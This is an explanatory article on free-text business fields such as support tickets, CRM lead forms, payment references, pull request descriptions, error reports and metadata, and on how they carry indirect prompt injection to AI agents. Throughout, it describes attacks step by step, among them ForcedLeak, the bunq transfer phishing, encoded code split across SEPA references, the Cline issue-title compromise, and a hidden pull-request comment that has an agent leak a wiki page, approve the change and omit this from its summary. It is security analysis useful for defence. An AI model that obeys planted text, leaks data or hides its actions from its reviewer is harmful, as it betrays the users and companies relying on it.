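# Free-text fields in business software as unmonitored channels for AI agents

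## Free-text fields, agents and what "unmonitored" means

A free-text field is a part of a business record, or of a request from one program to another, that accepts arbitrary text. Examples include the comment box on a support ticket, the notes on a customer's record, the description of a calendar event and the reference line of a bank transfer. For decades companies paid these fields little attention, because the text in them mostly had no effect until a person read it. AI agents now read and write these fields, so text entered by an outsider can steer an agent, and an agent can send confidential data out through a field. Often the company's staff do not check these fields, and its scanners and logs do not cover them.

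### Terms

Other fields restrict what anyone can enter. A ticket in Zendesk, a widely used help-desk program, has both kinds. According to Zendesk's developer documentation, a comment can contain whatever the customer types, but a ticket's priority must be "urgent", "high", "normal" or "low", so nobody can hide a paragraph there.

An *agent* is a language model that reads data and takes actions through software tools, with some independence from its user. FINRA's *Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, gives the example of an agent that reads an email, extracts the relevant data, queries internal databases and writes a full reply with no human involved. (Zendesk also uses "agent" for a human support worker, which makes its manuals confusing on this subject.)

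A *tool call* is one request by an agent to another program. For example, an assistant makes a tool call when it fetches the comments on a customer's ticket to tell a manager what the customer complained about. The *Model Context Protocol*, or MCP, is a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, so that developers don't have to build a new connection for every pairing of model and program. The integration company Workato, for instance, offers a ready-made *Zendesk Ticket Management MCP server*, whose tools include one that retrieves a ticket's comments and another that adds a public reply or an internal note. An agent connected to this server can read text written by people outside the company and post replies that they can see.

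*Indirect prompt injection* means placing instructions in data that a model later reads, so that it acts on them as if its user had given them. Suppose an outsider sends an employee a meeting invitation and writes in the description that any AI assistant should forward the employee's agenda to an outside address. That text is a *planted instruction*. When the employee asks the assistant about today's meetings, it reads the description along with everything else in the calendar and may forward the agenda. The attack works because a generative AI system, in FINRA's words, "cannot reliably distinguish" legitimate instructions from hidden malicious ones.

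*Data-loss prevention* (DLP) software scans content for sensitive data. When someone is about to share such data, the software gives a warning, blocks the sharing or records it. For example, a rule like those described in Google's *About DLP* can stop an employee from sharing a spreadsheet of credit card numbers with someone outside the company.

### One support ticket

A customer who wants to cancel an online order for a kettle might email the shop's support address. Zendesk turns the email into a ticket and records her as its requester and as the author of its first comment, which is also the ticket's description. She could also have used the help centre, chat, phone, social media or the API (the interface through which programs exchange data). Anyone who knows the support address can usually create a ticket by email without having an account with the shop. Zendesk does attach warning flags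 to some comments. Its *Ticket Comments* lists flags for an author who was not signed in, an author who was not part of the conversation and a message that the named user might not have sent.

The ticket is now stored in the shop's account on Zendesk's servers. Support staff can see the whole conversation, but the customer can see only the public comments and certain fields.

The first reader of a customer's email may well be an agent. On 20 April Zendesk (2026) released email agents that interpret an incoming message, answer questions from the company's knowledge sources and carry out procedures in connected systems. Zendesk gives "Cancel my order" as an example of a procedure. The agent strips out signatures, footers and earlier replies before it works on the message, so the text it processes differs slightly from what a person opening the email would see. It passes the ticket to a human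 if the customer asks for one, if the procedure requires it, or if it cannot confidently resolve the request. If it cancels an order without a handoff, no employee needs to read the email.

In a *write-back*, an agent writes text into a field of a business record. Zendesk says AI agents on its platform can add tags, update ticket fields and leave internal notes that the customer cannot see. Some of this text remains after the conversation ends. In Zendesk's chat product, an agent can fill in a notes field attached to the visitor rather than the chat. Zendesk advises companies to overwrite this field with a dash afterwards, in case old notes cause confusion when the visitor returns.

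If a person picks up the ticket, a model may already have summarised it. Zendesk generates summaries of up to 100 words from a ticket's public comments and, if the company chooses, its internal notes. When a support worker refreshes the summary, Zendesk stores it in a separate ticket field, where reports, reply templates and other programs can use it. A copy of the conversation can also leave the platform. One of Zendesk's examples for developers is a request for a script that fetches a ticket's public comments and has an OpenAI model summarise them. A single email about a kettle can therefore lead to several pieces of text that the customer did not write and that other software may read.

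### How much the fields hold, and who can reach them

A ticket can hold a lot of text. Zendesk's *Is there a character limit on ticket comments?* gives limits of 65,535 characters per comment, or roughly 11,000 English words, and 5,000 comments per ticket. A single field in customer relationship management (CRM) software, where companies keep records on customers and prospects, can hold even more. In NetSuite, Oracle's business suite, the limit depends on the field type the company picks. Oracle's *Custom Field Types* lists 300 characters for "free-form text" and up to 1,000,000 for "long text". A multi-line text field in Jira, where software teams track their tasks, holds about 32,000 characters, according to Atlassian's *Jira custom field description can't exceed 255 characters*.

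Payment references are far shorter. A transfer under SEPA, the euro payment scheme, carries 140 characters of unstructured text, and EACT, the European association of corporate treasurers, publishes rules for formatting it. Australia's real-time payment system, the New Payments Platform, carries up to 280 characters, according to *Capabilities*, a page by its operator, Australian Payments Plus. Westpac customers can see all 280 characters online, but the bank's page *How will Osko® and PayID® payments affect my bank statements and exports?* warns that statements and exports may shorten them. A low limit gives little protection. About 25 words fit into 140 characters, and Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a test in which two SEPA references carried attack text to a bank's AI assistant.

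Calendar descriptions fall in between. According to Google's calendar API reference, *Events*, the description can contain HTML formatting. The usual figure for its maximum length, about 8,192 characters, comes from Nylas' *Event Description Limits in Google Calendar and Microsoft Exchange*. Nylas is a company that connects other firms' software to calendars, so its figure is less trustworthy than one from Google would be.

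API metadata is the least familiar of these fields because hardly anyone outside a software team sees it. The payments company Stripe lets developers attach extra named values, such as an order number, to a payment or customer record. Stripe's *Metadata* lists a limit of 50 name-value pairs per object, with up to 40 characters for each name and 500 for each value, so a single payment can hold 25,000 characters of values.

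The table gives the usual arrangement for each field, but a company's settings can widen or narrow access. A pull request is a programmer's proposal to change shared code, and its description explains the change.

| Field | Length limit | Who can write | Who can read | Source of limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment reference (SEPA) | 140 characters | Anyone who sends a transfer | Payer, payee and their banks | EACT |
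| Payment description (New Payments Platform) | 280 characters | Anyone who sends a transfer | Payer, payee and their banks; statements may shorten it | Australian Payments Plus |
| CRM description (NetSuite) | 300 to 1,000,000 characters, by field type | Staff and connected programs; outsiders, if an enquiry form feeds the record | Staff with access to the record, connected programs | Oracle |
| Ticket comment (Zendesk) | 65,535 characters; 5,000 comments per ticket | Customers, people copied in, staff, AI agents | Public comment: customer and staff. Internal note: staff | Zendesk |
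| Calendar description (Google) | About 8,192 characters | The organiser, who may be an outsider; guests only if the organiser allows it | Organiser and guests | Nylas |
| Pull request description | No official figure found | The change's author; on a public project, often any registered user | Everyone with access to the project | |
| Document comment (Google Docs) | No official figure found | People with comment or edit rights | The document's collaborators | |
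| Form response (Google Forms) | No official figure found | Anyone the form admits, often the public | The form's owner and collaborators | |
| API metadata (Stripe) | 50 pairs; 40 characters per name, 500 per value | The company's own software | Programs holding the company's secret key or receiving Stripe's event messages | Stripe |

For security, the columns on writing and reading matter more than the one on length. If an outsider can write in a field that an agent reads, the outsider can reach the agent. If an agent can write in a field that an outsider can read, data can leak through it. Public ticket comments allow both, and so do calendar descriptions if the agent can create events and invite guests.

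Customers cannot write to Stripe's metadata directly and do not see it unless the company shows it to them. But the company's own code fills it in, and that code may copy in text that customers wrote, such as a gift message from the checkout page. Stripe then includes the text in the event messages it sends to the company's other systems, such as the one that fulfils orders. Stripe objects can also have a separate description, which Stripe says customers might see on their email receipts, so a developer who confuses the two fields can reveal an internal note to customers.

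### Three senses of "unmonitored"

A field can be unmonitored in the sense that no person reads it, no scanner inspects it, or no log keeps its text. In practice, a field can have one of these gaps without the others, and a company that has fixed one may believe it has fixed all three.

The subject line of a Zendesk ticket is a good example. Support staff read subjects all day, but the scanner Zendesk sells for finding sensitive data does not cover them. According to Zendesk's *Automatically detecting sensitive information for redaction*, the scanner highlights card numbers, passwords, home addresses and other personal data in ticket comments so that staff can black them out, but it does not work on ticket subjects. A card number can end up in the subject even if nobody typed it there, because when an email arrives with no subject, Zendesk fills the subject from the text of the first comment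 the first time someone updates the ticket in the staff interface. Google's DLP has a similar gap, since it skips comments in Docs and typed answers in Forms, both of which people read routinely.

In chat, the gap can be that no employee takes part in the conversation. Zendesk keeps a ticket for each conversation that a messaging AI agent handles from start to finish, and staff can open it. But according to Zendesk's *Understanding AI agent tickets for AI agent only conversations*, automatic redaction does not run on such a ticket unless the conversation escalates to a person. The API functions that list tickets also omit these by default. A company that pulls its tickets every night for review would therefore miss these conversations unless its programmers knew to request them.

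Not all logs hold the text. A *content log* keeps what someone read or wrote. For example, the sample record in Zendesk's *Ticket Audits* includes the full text of a comment. An *event log* records only that something happened, when it happened, which person or program did it, and what object it affected. The entry for an automatic redaction is close to an event log. According to Zendesk's *Automatically redacting sensitive information in tickets using triggers*, it gives the comment's ID, the name of the rule that fired and the tag that the rule added. Leaving out the text is sensible there, because a log that kept a redacted card number would undo the redaction, but it also means that an investigator cannot tell from the entry what the comment contained.

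A scanner can cover a field and still miss instructions meant for an agent. Zendesk's scanner detects personal data and up to ten patterns that the customer defines. Its standard checks would not flag an instruction to issue a refund, because the instruction contains no personal data. The feature costs extra, is off by default, and does not detect anything in comments that arrived before an administrator turned it on. Two companies with the same help-desk software can therefore differ considerably in what they monitor.

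### What changes when the reader is an agent

People abused free-text fields long before agents read them. *Preventing misuse and criminal communication through payment text fields*, by Australia's financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, describes offenders who use payment descriptions to threaten victims or to communicate without the police noticing. Those messages are aimed at human readers. Hackers have also long typed database commands into web forms, but those attacks need code and a programming mistake that a developer can find and fix. An instruction planted for an agent can be an ordinary sentence, and the agent has to read ordinary sentences to do its job.

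Suppose the email about the kettle had ended with a line stating that shop policy entitles the sender to a refund on every past order. A support worker would know the policy, or look it up, and ignore the line. An agent that can issue refunds might also ignore it, or it might issue them, depending on the model, its instructions and what the connected systems permit. The research firm Forrester drew a similar contrast about companies' help articles in *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge*, writing that a human reader "interprets ambiguity", whereas an agent "executes on what it reads". A company can rewrite its help articles with that in mind, but it can't control what customers write in a comment box.

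Agents also read text that previously went unread. A support worker skims the latest comment, while an agent may load the whole ticket, the customer's record and the metadata on the last payment before it answers. FINRA stresses that prompt injection requires no unauthorised access, because it misuses a system that already has legitimate access to the firm's data. The company's access controls treat the agent as an approved program using permissions that the company gave it.

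## How text typed by an outsider becomes an instruction

A planted instruction usually reaches an agent in five steps. An outsider types it into a field they can write to, such as a contact form or the reference line of a bank transfer. The company's software stores it in an ordinary record. Later, an employee or customer asks an agent a routine question. To answer, the agent fetches the record, and the field's text enters the model's *context*, meaning all the text the model works from when it writes. The model then writes an answer or makes another tool call, and the planted text can influence either one.

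The attacker does nothing after typing the text. A legitimate user sets off the attack, perhaps weeks later, by asking the agent a legitimate question. This makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to guess what the user will ask and which tools the agent has. But the questions are easy to guess. A salesperson with a new enquiry will ask what the person wants, and a bank customer will ask about recent payments.

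Some agents start work without a user asking them to. Zendesk's email agents begin when a message arrives, so an attacker can both write the text and trigger the attack by sending it, and can try again if it fails.

### Why models mix up data and instructions

Ordinary software can keep data and instructions apart. If someone types a database command into the name box of a well-written web form, the program passes the text to the database separately from its own commands, and the database stores it as a name without running it. A language model has no separate input for data, so it receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched record as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the whole sequence. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the vulnerability to this design,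 which cannot reliably keep instructions separate from data.

Developers label each part of the model's context as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and AI companies train their models to give the developer's instructions priority. This helps, but the model learns the priority from examples, and nothing in the software enforces it.

Software developers on the forum Hacker News debated in June whether a different kind of model could solve the problem, after tvissers (2026) posted *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent*. One commenter proposed two sets of tokens, one for instructions and one for data, so that text typed by an outsider could never arrive as an instruction token. Another replied that this would improve the odds but guarantee nothing, since the model would still have to learn to treat the two sets differently. A third described a restaurant listing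 in which the temperature of the dining room depends on whether the agent reveals company secrets. The listing contains only a false claim and no instruction, but an agent trying to book a warm dining room might reveal the secrets because of it.

These are forum comments, not research, but filters that look for commands without clearly defining them do seem to have this weakness. The refund line in the kettle email works the same way, since it doesn't tell the agent to do anything.

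Another difficulty is that users often want an agent to act on what a field contains. "Please cancel my order" is an instruction from an outsider, and carrying it out is the support agent's job. A rule to ignore all instructions in customer messages would prevent the agent from doing that job. The agent has to work out which requests the customer is entitled to make, which is hard to tell from the text of the message.

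### Two attacks by bank transfer

Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, tested an assistant that answers customers' questions in a bank's app. The tester sent €0.02 to a customer's account and planted an instruction in the transfer's description. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant fetched them, including the tester's transfer, and passed them to the model. The assistant then showed the customer a phishing message that posed as a request from the bank to log in again.

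This would be dangerous even if the assistant had no permission to move money. The message had two advantages over an ordinary phishing email. It appeared in the bank's own app, where customers have little reason to doubt it, and Blue41 points out that such a message can refer to the customer's real transactions.

The bank already had guardrails, meaning filters that look for malicious text. Blue41 found that these caught a crude attempt with high confidence but missed a more careful one, because its description avoided the stock phrases of prompt injection and resembled ordinary transaction data. The description became harmful only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and wrote a reply, and a filter that judges each description separately does not check that combination.

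Blue41's current post calls the customer "a leading European bank", but the first version, Vissers and Van hamme's (2026) *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, dated 29 April, identified it as bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The web address that tvissers posted in June also contains the name. The sum is two cents in the text but one cent in the Hacker News headline and in a picture caption in the current version. Anthropic's *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude* describes an assistant that resolves about 80% of support requests automatically, but Blue41 does not say which model it tested.

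This was a controlled demonstration, and Blue41 reports no harm to real customers. It says it checked the fixes with the bank. It does not say how many attempts it made, so the case shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked.

Positive Security found a different weakness at its own business bank, which it does not name. The bank's chatbot sometimes put text in its replies that the user's browser treated as part of the web page. If the text contained code, the browser ran it with the user's login. This is *cross-site scripting*, an old problem with well-known remedies.

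SEPA payment references cannot contain the angle brackets that web code needs, which is one reason they rarely lead to code injection. Positive Security got around this by encoding the forbidden characters with permitted ones and telling the chatbot how to decode them. The text was too long for one 140-character reference, so the testers split it over two one-cent transfers and told the chatbot to join the parts. When the user asked for the month's transactions, the chatbot assembled the code and put it in its reply. The character restriction protects conventional software, but it failed here because the model could decode the text itself.

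In the demonstration, the code only retrieved the user's email address from the bank and sent it to an outside server. According to Positive Security, the code could have done anything else in the session, although the bank's second login check might have stopped it from stealing money.

The testers were using live banking systems and did not want to send many suspicious transfers, so they repeated some of the instructions in the user's own request to the chatbot. The demonstration therefore shows that payment references can deliver the code, but it is weaker evidence that an innocent question would have been enough to trigger it.

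Positive Security reported the problem on 13 July 2026 and wrote again two days later after hearing nothing. The bank acknowledged the report at 14:06 that day and said at 16:34 that the issue should be fixed. It had initially misjudged the problem as one that users could inflict only on themselves. After the fix, the chatbot's replies displayed web code as plain characters, so browsers no longer ran it. This prevented the worst consequence, but a payment reference could still influence what the chatbot wrote.

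### Salesforce's web form

The best-documented attack through a business field is ForcedLeak, which affected Agentforce, the CRM company Salesforce's platform for building AI agents. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put an enquiry form on its website and turns each submission into a "lead", the record of a potential customer. Noma Security, a startup that sells protection for AI systems, used such a form to extract other leads' email addresses.

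*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reposts Noma's report on a security forum. Noma's researchers first asked the agent what colour red and yellow make. It answered "Orange", which showed that it would handle requests unrelated to sales. They then compared how much text the form's fields could hold. The first name and company fields held 40 characters each, and the last name and email fields held 80, which Noma considered too short. The description field held 42,000 characters, or roughly 7,000 words.

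The planted text was a numbered list of questions. Some were harmless, such as the one about colours, but one was a request for the email addresses of the company's leads. The last item was an instruction for the agent to end its message with an image whose URL contained those email addresses. Loading the image would send them to whoever owned the server at that URL.

The form Noma submitted had no effect until someone playing an employee asked the agent to check the lead, respond to the questions and draft an email with the results. The agent then looked up the addresses and produced the image link, and Noma's server received the data.

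Salesforce guarded against this with an *allowlist*, which limited the domains from which its pages could load images. But one domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Noma says the data could not have left without that domain, so the attack depended on the expired domain still being on the list as well as on the agent's behaviour.

The wording of the employee's request also matters because it told the agent to answer the lead's questions, so the agent was partly doing what its user had asked. Its mistake was to answer a question that it should not have answered for any stranger. Noma calls the wording its "final optimized prompt", which suggests that other requests worked less well. An employee who asked only for a one-line summary might not have triggered the leak.

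The Hacker News, a security news site, reported that ForcedLeak received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. According to Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, Noma reported the vulnerability to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce responded on 31 July. On 8 September Salesforce began to enforce a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output, and Noma published its findings on 25 September. Salesforce also regained control of the expired domain and, according to Willison in *ForcedLeak*, checked and corrected the list of domains from which its pages could load images.

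All of these repairs aim to stop data from leaving. Text from the web form could still reach the model. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce described the trusted list as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". Salesforce had made another change in August, requiring agents to get a person's confirmation before certain standard actions, including adding a comment to a case, cancelling an order and resetting a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* explain this change as a precaution against prompt injection, without mentioning ForcedLeak.

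Seven months after Noma's disclosure, researchers at Capsule Security also used a lead form to exploit an Agentforce agent. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes their demonstration, PipeLeak, in which the agent looked up many leads at once and sent the data out by email. An allowlist for web addresses does not stop an agent that has permission to send email.

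Capsule did much the same to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, through the comments field of a SharePoint form. In this demonstration, called ShareLeak, Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the behaviour as suspicious but did not stop the customer data from leaking.

Microsoft patched the flaw and rated its severity 7.5 out of 10. Salesforce's response is less clear. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that both companies issued patches. According to CSO Online, Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but called the way the data got out "configuration-specific", because customers could have switched on human approval. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Approving each email to an outside address is a modest burden for a company whose agent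 reads text from strangers, though Capsule has a point about the default settings.

### An attack with real victims

In all of these cases, the attackers were researchers, but public lists of AI incidents can hide this. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies PipeLeak and ShareLeak as an incident on the grounds that the flaws "were exploited in practice". CSO Online describes both as demonstrations by Capsule. Software wrote at least part of the OECD entry. Anyone who counts incidents from such a list will count some experiments as attacks.

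In February 2026 an attack compromised Cline, an open-source coding assistant with several million installations. Its developers manage the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where users report bugs by opening an "issue" with a title and a description. On 21 December 2025 the developers added an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to sort and respond to new issues.

*Clinejection* (2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, describes a vulnerable AI agent that anyone with a GitHub account could start by opening an issue. The software copied the issue's title into the agent's instructions, and the agent had permission to run commands on the computer where it worked. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message, in which he claimed that the agent needed to install a helper program first. In his test copy of the project, the agent installed his program every time he tried.

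That computer did not hold the credentials for publishing Cline, but the attacker could reach them indirectly. A project's automated jobs on GitHub share a store of software components called a cache. An attacker's program could fill the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, so that GitHub deleted the genuine components, and then put altered ones in their place. The job that published Cline's nightly test version would load the altered components at about 2 a.m. and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing credentials. Those credentials also worked for the main version.

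Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and tried to reach the company several more times. He got no substantive answer, so he published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day. Cline also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but later told Khan it had deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the surviving credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool. For about eight hours, anyone who installed or updated the tool also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without agreeing to it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower than the headline's 4,000, because one machine can download a package more than once.

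When Khan published, he could not confirm that the attacker had got in through an issue title. He had seen signs of tampering in Cline's automated jobs and thought the agent was the most obvious way in. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, then recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown user had opened it on 28 January, with a title copied from tests that Khan had left publicly visible. About five minutes later, the user closed the issue and changed its title to "user error", so a developer who looked through the list afterwards would have seen an unremarkable closed report.

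Bargury concludes with high confidence that this user stole the publishing credential and later released the altered version. He thinks the user was probably a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point, since OpenClaw is legitimate software and the attacker left Cline's main program unchanged. Still, thousands of downloads installed an agent that users had not chosen, and the attacker could have used the same access to deliver malware.

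Evidence of criminal use for profit is thinner. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) summarises a report by the security company Zscaler on two active campaigns in which attackers put instructions on malicious websites to make visiting agents send payments. The attackers used their own web pages, not fields in another company's records. The summary, which is also machine-written, mentions financial losses but gives no amounts.

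### How common planted instructions are, and how often they work

Blue41 and Noma sell protection against the kind of attack they describe, which gives them a reason to publish successes and leave out failures. Their findings are still credible, because Salesforce confirmed the flaw that Noma reported and Blue41 worked with the bank on a fix. But successful demonstrations cannot show how often attackers try this or how often their attempts succeed.

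Khodayari and colleagues studied both questions on the public web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, collected in October 2025, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. Many matches came from harmless pages, such as tutorials about it, so they reviewed the matches, some of them in groups, and kept only text that functioned as an instruction to an AI system. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million.

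Website operators had planted about 81% of these on their own sites. Another 18% were in material that others had supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and other user posts, which are the closest match to an outsider typing into a company's free-text field.

In a larger set of 15,387 instructions, which included results from two other search services, the most common aim was to make AI systems produce garbage. About 4,100 were instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material. Only 13 were attempts to extract secrets or an agent's hidden instructions, and 157 contained commands such as deleting a database. Customer-support agents were the main targets of both these groups.

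These counts are a minimum, and they are weak evidence about business software because the crawl mostly missed pages behind a login, where tickets, customer records and bank transactions are. A search for known phrases would also have missed text like Blue41's, which avoided them. The numbers may be growing. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

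To see how often the instructions worked, the researchers took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages they came from. They supplied each page in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. When the models received a page as plain text, they followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of trials, and the smallest models did so in 8%. Including the page's HTML code lowered the overall rate to 1.1%, probably because the code showed that the text was hidden from human visitors. Some of the drop also came from inputs that were too long for some models to process. Closed commercial models followed the instruction in 5 of 800 trials across all formats. In six trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

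The plain-text figure is probably the most relevant to business fields, because a program that fetches a payment reference or a ticket comment usually receives only the text, without a page around it. But even 8% is far below the success Khan had with Cline's agent. Most of the web instructions were generic, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, whereas Khan could read the agent's instructions and its list of permitted tools in Cline's public code and wrote his title to fit them. The trials also tested only summaries, and the models had no tools to misuse. The low averages are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe if it can run commands or send email.

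Researchers have also built simulated workplaces to test agents. The best known is AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that includes banking tasks. In these tasks, an agent handles payments and account records for a user, and some of the data it reads contains planted instructions, such as to send money to an attacker. Researchers can use AgentDojo to compare models and defences on the same attacks, but its original scores are for models that AI companies have since replaced.

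*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether planted text can change what people decide. An assistant built on GPT-5 recommended one of three options to a user, for instance in a travel or software purchase. The seller of one option knew nothing about the user and could not change the facts in its listing, but could add text for the assistant to read. The text told the assistant to favour that option, connect it with whatever the assistant knew of the user's needs and offer help with the next steps.

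This raised the share of users who accepted the seller's option by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments, compared with neutral text. Other language models played the users, so the effect on real buyers could be much smaller. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model. The agent in this experiment leaked no data and stayed within its permissions. A supplier could try the same thing in the product description field of a company's purchasing system, and the buyer would see only a well-argued recommendation.

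## Text that the agent reads and people do not see

In the earlier attacks, an employee who opened the Salesforce lead or looked at the bank transfer could have read the planted text. But business software often shows a person one version of a record's text and gives an agent another, so in other fields an attacker can write something that only the agent will read.

### Stored text and displayed text

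When someone saves a comment or description, the software stores a string of characters, which may include formatting codes. A web page *renders* this string, meaning that the browser acts on the codes and shows the result. A program that requests the same record through the API usually gets the stored string itself. Suppose a programmer saves this description of a code change:

`Corrects the rounding of invoice totals. <!-- Ask Priya before merging -->`

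The second part is an HTML comment, a note that browsers do not display. A colleague who opens the page sees only the first sentence, while an agent that fetches the description through the API gets the comment too. Software teams also put such comments in templates to tell authors what to write under each heading, so a hidden comment is not in itself a sign of an attack.

A formatted email can carry white text on a white background into a support ticket. If the agent receives the email as HTML, its input includes the colour setting, but if the software first converts the email to plain text, that setting is lost and the hidden text looks like the rest of the message.

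Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also contains invisible characters, including counterparts of the English letters, digits and punctuation marks. Someone can write a whole sentence in these counterparts and nothing will show on the screen, though not all models can read it. The method needs no formatting codes, so it can also work in plain-text fields, but not in SEPA payment references, which allow only a restricted set of characters.

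Sometimes the screen shows only part of the text. Email programs collapse quoted replies, and a list of sales leads may show only the first few words of each description. People can click to see the rest, but few do if the visible part looks routine. Other fields appear only on screens that employees rarely open, and some don't appear on any screen.

### A hidden comment in Azure DevOps

Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for managing software projects. It can hold a project's code, a wiki for documentation, and pipelines, which are automated jobs that test or release software. Microsoft's MCP server lets agents work with all of these. On 21 July 2026, the company Manifold Security published an attack on this setup by Francisco Rosales, one of its researchers. Secure.com's *Invisible Ink* (2026) describes the steps.

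Rosales put instructions in an HTML comment in a pull request's description. On the web page, the pull request looked like a small change with a tidy explanation. When a reviewer asked a coding agent to review it, the MCP server returned the whole description and the agent followed the hidden instructions. It started a release pipeline in another project, opened a confidential wiki page there and posted the contents as a comment on the attacker's pull request. The hidden text also told the agent to approve the change and not to mention any of this in its summary. Manifold confirmed the attack with Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

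The attacker needs permission to open a pull request in one project, which is harder for a stranger than sending a bank transfer, but a contractor or someone with a stolen account could do it. The attacker doesn't need access to the project that holds the secrets, because the agent works with the reviewer's permissions, and reviewers are often senior staff with access to many projects. The stolen text appears on the pull request's page, where the reviewer might notice it, but the attacker may already have copied it by then.

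Microsoft had already built a defence called *spotlighting*, which puts markers around outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the server applied spotlighting to pipeline output and wiki pages but not to pull request descriptions. Applying it to the descriptions would make the attack harder but not impossible, since the model can still follow text inside the markers. The reviewer would still see the same page.

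Microsoft acknowledged Manifold's report and assessed the problem's urgency, but according to Secure.com it had not released a fix as of 22 July. In August it made a hosted version of the server generally available. InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) says Claude Code could not yet connect to that version, so Manifold's test with Claude Code probably used the version that developers install themselves. In a blog post on 21 April, Microsoft (2026) described differences between the two versions' tools, so a company that uses both should check each one for a fix.

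### Error reports that resemble repair advice

The Sentry service collects reports of errors in websites and apps. To let visitors' browsers send these reports, a website includes a Sentry credential called a DSN in its public code. Anyone can copy the DSN and use it to submit reports, but not to read existing ones. According to HEAL Security, the sender controls fields including the error message, tags, user information and the stack trace, which shows what the program was doing when it failed.

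Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes how the company used this to attack coding agents. Tenet submitted a false error report with a section called "Resolution" that imitated Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked an agent to fix the error, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and followed the advice, which ran Tenet's code on the developer's computer. According to Tenet, code installed this way could reach cloud keys, GitHub credentials and the addresses of private code repositories. The attacker needs less access than in Azure DevOps, because anyone can find the DSN by visiting the target company's website.

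Tenet did not need to hide the text. It was visible to any developer who opened the report in Sentry, but the developer had left the reading to the agent. On a web page, layout and labels help a person tell Sentry's words from the words that came with the error, but the MCP server returns everything as text. Tenet also gave its false advice the same structure as real advice. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the code even when they had instructions to ignore it.

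The attack's reach is harder to judge. Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations, but a DSN is public by design, so the figure shows how many organisations an outsider could send false reports to, not how many let an agent act on them. Tenet also says more than 100 agents acted on its false reports in "controlled testing". SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* describes these as assistants at more than 100 companies, including a Fortune 100 technology firm, which suggests that the tests reached real businesses. Neither figure gives a success rate, because both leave out agents that read a false report and did nothing. Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, calls this a new class of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* compares it to indirect prompt injection, which seems the better description.

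Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, and Sentry added a content filter. A filter can block the wording Tenet used. But genuine error reports are full of commands and file names, so it is hard to block every dangerous report without losing useful ones.

### Metadata and tool descriptions

Metadata is information about a piece of data, such as where it came from. It can carry a planted instruction, just as a comment can, if the software copies it into the model's context. Developers may still treat it as harmless labelling.

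Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran tested this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) with a program that tracks German electricity demand and adjusts generation. A language model explained each adjustment to the human operator in one sentence. The attacker controlled only the text naming each reading's source, and could not change the numbers or see the model's instructions.

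The researchers tried five kinds of attack on three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini. The attacks succeeded in seven of the 15 combinations, four of them on Gemini. Attempts to extract information from earlier in the prompt, such as assumptions about the grid's capacity, worked on all three models, while attempts to disrupt the data format worked on none.

This is weak evidence about how often such attacks succeed. The paper counts an attack as successful if it worked in most attempts, but elsewhere reports one trial per combination. Some results also differ between its chart and its table, and all three models are old. The experiment does show that a source label can be enough to influence a model. To steal the information, an attacker would still need a way to read the explanation.

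Tool descriptions are another kind of metadata. An MCP server gives the agent a description of what each tool does and how to use it. Users rarely read these descriptions. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path*, the name and summary that a user sees can stay the same while the text that guides the agent changes.

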